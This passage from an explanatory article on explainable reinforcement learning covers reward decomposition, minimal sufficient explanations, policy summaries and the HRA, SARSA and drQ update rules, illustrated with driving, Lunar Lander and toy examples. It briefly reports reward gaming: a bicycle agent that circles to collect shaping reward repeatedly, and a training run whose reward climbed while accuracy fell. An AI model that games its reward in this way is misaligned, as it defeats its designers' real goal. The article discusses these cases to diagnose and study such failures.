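# Reward Decomposition and Policy Summaries as Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

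## What is there to explain when a trained agent does well?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has produced agents that play video games and control robots, and researchers are developing others for driving and medical treatment. Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to make such agents understandable to people. Two of its methods are reward decomposition, which splits the future reward behind a decision into named parts, and the policy summary, which shows a person a few chosen moments of an agent's behaviour instead of hours of it. Such methods are needed because an agent can score very well at a task without anyone, including its builders, being able to explain how it does so.

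### States, rewards and Q-values

An agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a real road. At each time step it observes a state, the information it has about its situation, which for a car might be its speed, its lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. A designer decides beforehand what earns reward and what loses it. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another form a Markov decision process. The agent usually starts without knowing the rewards or the probabilities and has to learn from experience.

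A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, with later rewards usually discounted, and training aims at a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. Discounting multiplies each successive reward by a further factor of $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

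With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 over three steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. The return depends almost entirely on the next reward when $\gamma$ is close to 0, while distant rewards keep nearly their full weight when it is close to 1.

Most of what follows depends on the Q-value, which is the return expected from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and an action $a$,

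$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen under that policy. An agent that has good estimates of these values can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in whatever state it finds itself. Computer scientists call this choice greedy, which is a slightly misleading word, since a Q-value already takes the future into account.

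The agent has to learn the estimates. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for doing so, it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$, and then moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. For small problems a table can hold one number for each state and action. For large ones a neural network does the estimating, and the usual design is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms never estimate Q-values at all, but reward decomposition and the best-known kind of policy summary both started from agents that do.

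### One decision and three numbers

Imagine a self-driving car that has come up behind a slow lorry. Its reward takes several things into account, progress and crashing among them. In this state the car has three actions open to it, with these Q-values:

| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| Overtake | 6 |
| Follow | 5 |
| Brake | 1 |

The greedy choice is to overtake. Following has a fairly close value, and braking has a much lower one. These values do not show what the car could gain or lose by overtaking. A 6 could be the sum of a large expected gain from progress and a large expected loss from crashing, or it could come from a modest gain at hardly any risk. The difference would matter a good deal to most passengers.

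*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) argues that a person can compare Q-values to see how strongly an agent prefers an action, but gets no insight into the benefits and drawbacks behind the preference. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-value of swerving does not show which. They also mention the computer game Dota 2, where the reward used to train agents combines more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth, and the agent receives only their sum.

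A single Q-value also hides the timing of the rewards. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to answer questions about agents, points out that one can split a Q-value by kind of reward or by when each reward should arrive. The car's 6 might come mostly in the next few seconds or be spread over the rest of the journey. Amitai and Amir (2021) stress in *I Don't Think So* that a Q-value is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong, and that two agents' Q-values need not be on the same scale.

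### What a high return leaves out

The return is a better guide than a single Q-value to whether an agent does well, because it sums the rewards the agent actually received. But it is not much better for understanding how the agent earns those rewards. A high average return shows that the agent collected plenty of reward, as its designer defined it, in the situations it met in testing.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained four agents, similar to the imaginary car, to drive on a simulated multi-lane highway. One of them, the Good Citizen, earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Another, Fast and Furious, earned 1, 5 and 8 points for the same three things. Both lost 3 points for a crash, which also ended the run, so much of the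 penalty for crashing was the loss of future rewards. Each agent could do very well by its own measure and still drive very differently from the other.

Even the designer of a reward function can't reliably read an agent's priorities off it. Septon and colleagues trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, with 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and 20 to 160 for eating a ghost. The agent that learned from these rewards without any extra weighting concentrated on normal pills, which were worth the least, because the maze holds so many of them. To establish what their own agents preferred, the researchers had to observe Q-values and actions over several full games. Amitai and Amir also report that different reward settings can change behaviour in ways developers don't expect, especially in fields such as healthcare where it is not obvious what the reward should be.

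In most cases, people can't understand a policy by reading it directly. The highway agents used a network that is small by current standards, with 25 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units, yet it has roughly 75,000 weights.

The remaining option is to watch the agent at work, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, say has two drawbacks. Much of what an agent does is uninteresting (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people watching long recordings may stop early or lose attention and miss important moments. Watching for longer would not cover every situation either. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, observe that even a very experienced driver will never have considered many of the states an autonomous vehicle can encounter, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car.

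### Four questions about success

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, in *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a set of conference slides, begin with the question "Why is this agent's strategy so successful?" It is a natural thing to ask, but it can mean at least four things. Asked of the car behind the lorry, they are:

- Why did it take this action? The car could have followed the lorry, and it overtook.
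- What is it pursuing? Over many drives it may favour speed, or a particular lane, and accept more or less danger in exchange.
- How capable is it, and where does it fail? It may handle lorries well and roadworks badly.
- What caused its high return? The reason could lie in something the policy does, in the way the designer set the reward, in the training, or in test roads that happened to be easy.

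An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. If the car overtook because its predicted progress was better that way, this explains the manoeuvre, but a prospective buyer learns nothing from it about how the car handles roadworks.

Septon and colleagues recount that reward decomposition began as a way to make learning more efficient, and that researchers only later used it to explain single actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues aim to explain why an agent prefers one action to another in a particular state. They do this with component values, the part of each Q-value that comes from one named kind of reward. The method also bears on what an agent is pursuing. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as giving information in terms of the agent's objectives. But the component that matters most in one overtaking decision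 may matter little on an empty road, so a claim about the car's general priorities needs component values from a range of states.

Amir and Amir wanted policy summaries to show people what an agent can and cannot do, so that they could choose between agents or decide how much autonomy to allow one. A person who can anticipate where a self-driving car will do badly, for example, can be ready to take the wheel. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, picks out moments when the choice of action matters a great deal. They argue that a summary showing only undisturbed motorway driving would teach the viewer very little compared with one in which the car overtakes or brakes for a person stepping into the road. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) hope that human review can guard against harm from failures in training and bring out the strengths of agents that succeed.

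Neither reward decomposition nor policy summaries were designed to establish what caused a high return. This is easy to overlook, because "why is it so successful?" sounds like a request for a cause. In their slides, Lage and colleagues sort earlier research using two different questions: why an agent took a certain action in a certain state, and how it will act in other states. They then judge a summary by how accurately people can predict the agent's actions from it. Someone could predict those actions perfectly without knowing why the agent's policy earns more than another. Milani and colleagues warn that users should not infer a causal relationship from any explanation of an agent that provides only correlations.

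### Local and global explanations

The field is most commonly divided into local explanations, which concern a single decision, and global explanations, which concern the agent's behaviour as a whole. Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation might give the reasons why it prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global one might present patients in various conditions, together with the treatment the agent would assign to each. They add that local explanations mostly concern decisions the agent has already made, whereas people should be able to learn from a summary of its strategy what to expect before they rely on it.

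Reward decomposition is local by this definition, and a policy summary is global. Septon and colleagues note that a local explanation can describe one decision in detail and still give no information about how the agent behaves in other contexts. A clip of the car overtaking in a summary shows what the car does, but not the expected gains and losses behind that action. Amir and colleagues suggested adding explanations of single decisions to a summary.

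A second common division concerns when the explanation arises. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, separates intrinsic methods, which make the agent interpretable by design, from post-hoc methods, which interpret an agent after training. Septon and colleagues count reward decomposition as intrinsic because the agent learns its component values during training and acts on their sum. This provides only modest transparency, because the network that produces the component values remains as hard to read as any other. HIGHLIGHTS is post-hoc, since it needs only a trained agent with Q-values and a simulator to run it in.

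*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: a whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a single action. Policy summaries belong to the policy level, where the survey lists 29 works. Reward decomposition belongs to the action level, among methods that justify an action by its expected outcomes. Ten of the works in that group do so in terms of reward, and eight of those use reward decomposition. Researchers have not agreed on one scheme, and Milani and colleagues place reward decomposition with methods that explain an agent through its training and its task. These schemes record what a method sets out to explain, but researchers have less often examined how well it succeeds compared with the alternatives. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents compared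 their method's explanations with those of another method.

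## How does reward decomposition explain a choice?

The imaginary car had a Q-value of 6 for overtaking the lorry and 5 for following it. Reward decomposition splits each of these values into a few numbers that add up to it.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Designers usually build a reward by adding several components. The car might earn points for progress and for driving in the correct lane, and lose points for crashing and for burning fuel. With reward decomposition, the agent receives these amounts separately, as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) with one entry per component. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of a simple game about landing a spacecraft, returns a vector with four entries, which cover the outcome (a crash or a safe landing), guidance along the way, fuel for the main engine and fuel for the side engines. A program that returns only the sum has to be rewritten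 to return the parts, and *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to do this.

If $C$ is the set of components and $R_c(s,a)$ is the reward from component $c$, the whole reward is

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a).$$

The component value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ has the same definition as the Q-value, except that it counts only rewards from component $c$:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,R_{c,t+1} + \gamma R_{c,t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{c,t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right].$$

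The component values then add up exactly to the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

To see why, suppose a car earns 2 for progress in the first step of a drive, then earns 3 for progress and loses 1 for fuel in the second, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Adding up by step gives 2 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 3.8. Adding up by component gives 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 for progress and −0.9 for fuel, which also total 3.8. A Q-value is an average over many possible drives, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, even when the parts depend on one another, as progress and crashing do. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive the result from this property, called linearity of expectation. They point out that each component can be any function of the state and the action, however complex,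 as long as the designer adds the components together at the end.

All the component values must be calculated for the same policy. Each one is how much of one kind of reward the car can expect while it pursues the total, which is usually less than it could earn by pursuing that component alone. A car trained only to avoid crashes might never leave the kerb, so its crash value should not be added to the progress value of a car that drives fast. Some learning algorithms do not keep the policy the same across components, but for now we assume that the component values are correct.

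A designer who doubled the weight on fuel could therefore calculate new Q-values for the existing policy without more training. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that this would not show how a car trained with the new weights would drive.

### Reward bars and reward differences

Suppose the car has these component values for its two best actions:

| Component | Overtake | Follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
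| Progress | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Lane | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Crash | −5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Fuel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total (Q-value) | 6 | 5 | +1 |

Reward bars are a bar chart of the component values of one or more actions in a state, in this case the columns for overtaking and following. Bars above the line are expected gains and bars below it are expected losses. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested such charts on people with no training in AI. For the car, the bars show that overtaking combines an expected gain of 12 with an expected loss of 6. The Q-values alone could also have meant a modest gain at hardly any risk.

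Reward bars are less useful for seeing which components decided between two actions. Progress has the tallest bar whether the car overtakes or follows, but 6 of its 9 points are common to both actions. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the extreme case, in which a component's value is large but nearly the same for every action, so it hardly affects the decision.

Subtraction removes whatever the two actions have in common. A reward difference explanation, or RDX, consists of the component values of one action minus those of another:

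$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

A positive entry is a reason for preferring $a_1$ and a negative entry is a reason against it. The last column of the table gives the RDX for overtaking rather than following: +3, +2, −3.5 and −0.5. These add up to 1, the gap between the Q-values. The entry for crashing is the largest in magnitude, even though progress has the tallest bars.

The −3.5 is relative to following the lorry, which has its own expected crash loss. An expected loss also combines probability with severity. Without discounting, a crash value of −5 could mean a 5% chance of losing 100 points or a 50% chance of losing 10.

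The labels also refer to kinds of reward, not events. If a crash ends the drive, the car earns no further reward for progress, which lowers its progress value. The crash bar alone therefore understates how much a crash would reduce the total reward, as it would for the highway agents of Septon and colleagues.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX with four entries is easy to understand, but one with ten or more may not be. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore shorten the RDX to a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. MSX+ is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. MSX− is the smallest set of disadvantages that every item in MSX+ is needed to outweigh.

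The first step is to add up the disadvantages of $a_1$ compared with $a_2$:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|.$$

MSX+ is then the smallest set of components whose total is greater than $d$:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of components in the set $M$. A program can find it greedily, by taking the advantages from largest to smallest until their total exceeds $d$. It can't miss a smaller set this way, because no three advantages, say, have a larger total than the three largest. Where several sets of the same size would do, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest total, which is also the one that the greedy method finds.

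For MSX−, they define the just-insufficient advantage, the total of MSX+ without its smallest item:

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c.$$

MSX− is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this amount:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v.$$

The program again starts with the largest disadvantage. If the chosen disadvantages outweigh MSX+ with its smallest item removed, they also outweigh it with any larger item removed instead, so every item has to stay.

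For the car, the calculation goes like this:

1. The disadvantages of overtaking are 3.5 for crashing and 0.5 for fuel, so $d = 4$.
2. Progress contributes 3, which is too little. Adding lane brings the total to 5, which is more than 4, so MSX+ is progress and lane.
3. Without lane, the smaller of the two, 3 points remain, so $v = 3$.
4. Crashing alone accounts for 3.5, which is more than 3, so MSX− is crash.

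The car prefers to overtake because better progress and a better lane together outweigh a larger expected loss from crashing. The decomposition also shows that better progress alone would not have been enough, which a list of advantages would not reveal.

The explanation no longer mentions fuel, although the calculation included it in the 4 points that the advantages had to beat. Leaving it out also makes the decision look less close, because a reader who adds up the remaining items gets 5 against 3.5, a margin of 1.5, when the real margin is 1.

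If an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, which indicates that the action is better in every respect. When every reason is necessary, the MSX is as long as the RDX. The number of reasons also depends on how the designer divided up the reward. If the designer had merged progress and lane into one component, the MSX+ would have a single item, even though the car and its decision were the same.

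Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, regard such explanations as certificates for an agent's preferences, because the numbers account for the whole preference. But an agent can have a certified preference for a bad action. In their Cart Pole example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They built its Q-values from named predictions, such as where the cart would be, instead of named rewards. Near the right end of the track, the agent preferred to push the cart left, and the main reason in the MSX was the cart's position. In the mirror-image state near the left end, it still preferred to push left, which would take the cart off the track, and the MSX was about the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had never learned how important the left boundary was, presumably because it had rarely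 been there in training.

### How many reasons a choice needs

The idea of a minimal explanation is older than its use with learned rewards. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explained recommendations from planning software that had a complete model of its environment. One program advised undergraduates on which courses to take, and another helped people with dementia wash their hands. Each explanation is made up of terms, and each term is the reward for reaching some condition, such as having completed six courses, multiplied by how often the plan is expected to reach it.

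They set a stricter standard than Juozapaitis and colleagues later did. An explanation had to prove that the recommended action was better than all the others, with any term it left out counted at its worst possible value. In the car example, this rule would allow an explanation to leave out very little. Overtaking is worth 6 and the next best action is worth 5, so counting the omitted terms at their worst would have to lower the value of overtaking by less than 1 point in total.

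The explanations were still fairly short. For course advice, one term was enough in 134 of 182 states and two were enough in the other 48, out of a possible four. For handwashing, 382 randomly generated starting states needed between two and six terms out of 19. Explanations tended to need more terms when the best two actions were close in value. In the course-advice problem, the second-best action had on average 46% of the value of the best one where one term was enough, and 81% where two were needed.

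Khan and colleagues also showed explanations to 37 students, who often wanted to know why one action was better than another, especially when they had preferred the latter. The researchers extended their program to show the same terms for both actions. The RDX is also designed to explain why one action is better than another.

*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), introduced the RDX and the first version of the MSX, which contained only advantages. The test was a small grid where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit. Lightning strikes some squares more often than others and ends the game if it hits the agent. The researchers used nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning.

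In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving up. Four reward types counted against this choice, totaling 0.20, while the three largest advantages totaled 0.22, so the MSX had three items. The MSX for moving right instead of left had only one item, because a single fruit contributed 0.14 and the disadvantages totaled about 0.12. Erwig and colleagues then computed the MSX for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy and found that one component out of a possible eight was enough in the vast majority of cases.

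This is encouraging, but the grid is a toy problem in which every fruit is worth the same, and the count includes easy comparisons as well as close ones. The count also measures only how short the explanations are. User studies would have to test whether they help anyone.

These explanations are shorter than those of Khan and colleagues partly because they compare only two actions at a time. An action may beat one alternative for one reason and a second alternative for another, and an explanation that covers both has to include both reasons. Another reason, according to Juozapaitis and colleagues, is that they weigh the advantages against the disadvantages the agent predicted, rather than the worst that could happen, since the agent's preference rests on those predictions. Because each MSX compares only two actions, the MSX for overtaking over following does not mention braking, and showing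 that the car's choice beats every alternative takes a separate MSX for each one.

Erwig and colleagues also argue that the older method suits only problems with few states, because it treats every state as its own component. This seems unfair, because Khan and colleagues describe a version that needs only one term for each value of each part of the reward, and they ran it on a course-advice problem with 117.4 million states. Once the program had worked out the best plan, it produced an explanation in about a second on a laptop.

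### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues' most interesting finding comes from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft safely on a pad. At each step it fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none of them. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the standard version, a safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and firing the engines subtracts a small amount. The agent also gains points at every step for getting closer to the pad, slowing down, staying upright and having its legs on the ground.

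These last items are shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning. An untrained agent that fires its engines at random will hardly ever land, so without shaping rewards it would have very little to learn from. The real goal is still to land without crashing.

Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into eight components, including four shaping rewards based on angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. Two of the three learning methods they tried produced agents that landed consistently. The researchers were surprised to find from these agents' component values that the shaping rewards almost entirely determined their decisions.

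Their example is a state near the pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most. But speed and distance from the pad were the dominant components in the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing. They report that other decisions generally looked the same, although they don't say how many they examined.

MacGlashan and colleagues later found something similar with a different kind of agent and a different measure. They estimated each component's influence, meaning how far the agent's action would shift if that component were removed from the Q-value. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, and the researchers suggest "possible overreliance on shaping rewards". The influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell.

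A developer would not learn any of this from the score. Gymnasium counts an episode as a solution if it reaches 200 points. Since a landing is worth 100 and fuel can only reduce the total, at least 100 of those points must come from shaping. An agent could therefore score 200 whether it pursues the landing reward or mostly follows the shaping rewards, and the difference doesn't matter in practice as long as following the shaping rewards leads to a landing.

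Reward decomposition does not always explain a choice. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such accidents. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Riding in a circle then earns nothing overall, and the best policy is the same as without shaping. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward guarantees that the best policy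 stays the same.

Their result has a useful consequence for the RDX. Add up the shaping rewards from state $s_0$ onwards, with discounting, and each later potential appears twice with opposite signs:

$$\left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \gamma\left(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that the potential is zero once the episode is over. The total depends only on the state in which the agent starts, so it is the same for every action there and vanishes from the RDX. If shaping rewards dominate an RDX, and the component values are accurate, they can't be purely of this safe kind.

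In the game's code, *lunar_lander.py*, the shaping reward is the change in a score based on distance, speed, tilt and leg contact. This is close to the formula of Ng and colleagues, but it lacks the factor $\gamma$, which Juozapaitis and colleagues set to 0.99. On the last step, the 100 points gained for landing or lost for crashing also replace the shaping reward. So the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy for this reward is also the best one for landing.

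The finding may be less worrying than it sounds, because the changes in the score over a whole flight add up to roughly its final value minus its initial value. A safe landing more or less means ending near the pad, slow and upright, and a flight that ends that way earns a high shaping reward.

Even if the landing bonus mattered a great deal, it would hardly show up in an RDX. Each action lasts a fiftieth of a second, and component values are calculated as if the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A competent agent will probably land safely whichever engine it fires now, so the landing component is nearly the same for both actions and cancels out. Discounting shrinks it further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 100 points that is 200 steps away is worth only about 13, and MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown.

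The bars are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish that the agent has learned the wrong thing. One way to investigate is to change the reward and train again, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and in many episodes the robot did not move at all. They cut the penalty to a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually during training. These robots made significantly more forward progress early in training than those with the full penalty, so the penalty had probably been discouraging movement.

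Mistakes in reward design are common enough to make such checks worthwhile. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) finds several widespread flaws in reward design across 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book about training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward rises and test results fall, Verma advises looking first at the separate components of the reward.

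Developers can see where an agent's score came from by recording each reward component as the agent earns it, which is much easier than learning component values. For Lunar Lander, the record would show how much of the score came from shaping. But it could not show why the agent fired its main engine near the pad instead of doing nothing, because it contains no rewards for the action the agent did not take.

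## Do the component values describe the agent that acts?

Component values add up to the Q-value only if they all describe returns under the same policy. To explain the trained agent's actions, that policy must also be the one the agent follows. Whether both conditions hold depends on the rule the agent uses to learn its component values.

### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three such rules. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate of $Q_c(s,a)$ after each step a little way towards

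$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $r_c$ is the reward just received from component $c$ and $a'$ is an action in the new state $s'$. The rules differ only in their choice of $a'$:

| Method | Next action $a'$ in the update | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | $\arg\max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$, the best action for component $c$ alone | A different one for each component |
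| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent actually takes next | The training policy, random exploration included |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | $\arg\max_{a'} \sum_{k} Q_k(s',a')$, the best action overall | The best policy for the whole reward |

Decomposed SARSA is the oldest of the three. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum. If every subagent learns by SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates using the action actually taken next, the whole agent reaches an optimal policy. If every subagent uses Q-learning, the agent does worse, because each subagent learns as though it will choose the next action, but the arbitrator chooses it. *Prioritized Soft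 Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this problem the "illusion of control".

HRA has this problem, as van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues acknowledged in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted agents to learn faster and were not trying to explain them. A network can learn the value of a single piece of fruit much more easily than the value of a whole game, because the fruit's value depends on little more than where the agent is and whether the fruit is still there. They accepted a policy that is good but usually not the best in exchange for this easier learning, and stated that the sum of HRA's values differs from the true optimal Q-values.

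Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from an earlier algorithm for several cooperating agents. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues had already described the same rule, which they called "empathic" planning. Later methods that use neural networks also update every component with the best action overall, including the one in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) and RD², from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021).

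### An agent that waits forever

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an agent can take gold worth 10 points, take treasure worth 15, or wait. Taking either one ends the episode, while waiting earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to take the treasure.

Under HRA, each component's value for waiting is calculated as if the agent will next take the best action for that component. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the gold component, whose best next action is to take the gold, and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 for the treasure component, whose best next action is to take the treasure. The total is 22.5, which is more than the 15 for taking the treasure now, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice with the same values at every later step, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

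Under drQ, both components use the action that is best overall, which is to take the treasure. Waiting therefore has a value of 0 in the gold component, since an agent that takes the treasure next will never have the gold, and 13.5 in the treasure component. The total is less than the 15 for taking the treasure immediately, so the agent takes the treasure.

Decomposed SARSA also gets the decision right, but its values are slightly different. If the agent picks an action at random 10% of the time during training, the three methods value waiting as follows:

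| Method | Gold | Treasure | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| drQ | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The 0.3 is for gold that the agent sometimes takes by accident while it is exploring.

Laroche and colleagues call a state where an HRA agent gets stuck an attractor. With two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting wins whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is greater than the larger reward. For 10 and 15, this means any discount factor above 0.6. The underlying error is that HRA adds up the best outcome for each component, although the agent can take only one action:

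$$\sum_{c} \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \;\geq\; \max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a').$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every component at once, so HRA overestimates most where the components disagree.

An agent can get stuck even if it has no option to wait. Laroche and colleagues describe one that stands against a wall with three pieces of fruit around it. Every step towards one piece takes it further from the other two, and with a discount factor above 0.5 it walks into the wall indefinitely. They also saw an agent get stuck in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man in an 11-by-11 maze. The HRA agent played almost perfectly with a discount factor of 0.4, but with 0.9 it went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came too close.

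Lowering the discount factor can fix the behaviour without fixing the explanation. In the gold example with a factor of 0.5, HRA values waiting at 12.5 (5 for gold plus 7.5 for treasure), so the agent correctly takes the treasure. But the RDX for taking the treasure rather than waiting would still show a disadvantage of 5 points of gold. The agent gives up no gold by taking the treasure, because if it waited it would take the treasure next anyway.

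HRA's errors also have a predictable direction. Once learning has finished, each HRA value is the most that any policy could earn from that component, so every bar is at least as high as the true one. Expected gains look too large and expected losses too small. The error in an RDX can go either way, because an RDX shows the difference between two bars and both can be too high by different amounts.

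Component values can add up exactly and support a high score without describing the agent that acts. Van Seijen and colleagues tried a version of HRA that learns the component values of an agent moving completely at random. These values add up exactly because they all belong to one policy. An agent using this kind of value scored 25,304 points at Ms. Pac-Man, against 15,693 for a human player. An agent that really moved at random would score about 300.

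### Fear of mistakes the agent never makes

An agent has to explore while it learns, or it would never discover that an unfamiliar action is better. In the usual method, ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Developers normally switch exploration off after training, but the values learned by SARSA still include the consequences of exploration.

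*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* gives a clear example, an agent that had to attack one of four quadrants at every decision in a simple strategy game. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friendly forts and towns. It learned by decomposed SARSA over 30,000 games, with ε falling from 0.9 to 0.1. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Yet its reward bars often showed large expected losses from friendly damage, even for attacks on enemies.

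The bars were correct for the agent in training, which still attacked its own side at random from time to time, but wrong for the agent the participants were watching. A few participants noticed the error, which the researchers call "paranoia" and traced to SARSA only after investigating.

Reducing ε almost to zero before training ends is not enough, as Juozapaitis and colleagues explain. Reward bars and RDXs compare the chosen action with actions the agent would not choose, and an agent that hardly ever tries those actions will estimate their values poorly. A rule like drQ avoids this problem because the agent can take random actions while its updates assume that the best action will follow.

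Values like these can also change what the agent does. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent using the values of a random policy will refuse to cross a bridge, because someone taking random steps would probably fall off. The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues similarly struggled to finish a level when only a few pellets were left, because the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed those for eating pellets. The researchers had to rescale the values. A SARSA agent explores much less than a random policy does, so the effect should be milder. But if the agent keeps away from friendly forts because it once attacked them by accident, a tall bar for friendly damage accurately explains why, even if that damage is now unlikely.

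### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ learns the right component values under certain conditions. If $Q_c^t$ is the estimate after $t$ updates and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, then with probability 1

$$Q_c^t(s,a) \to Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{for every component, state and action.}$$

The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. The agent must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates $\alpha_t$, which set how far each update moves an estimate, must satisfy

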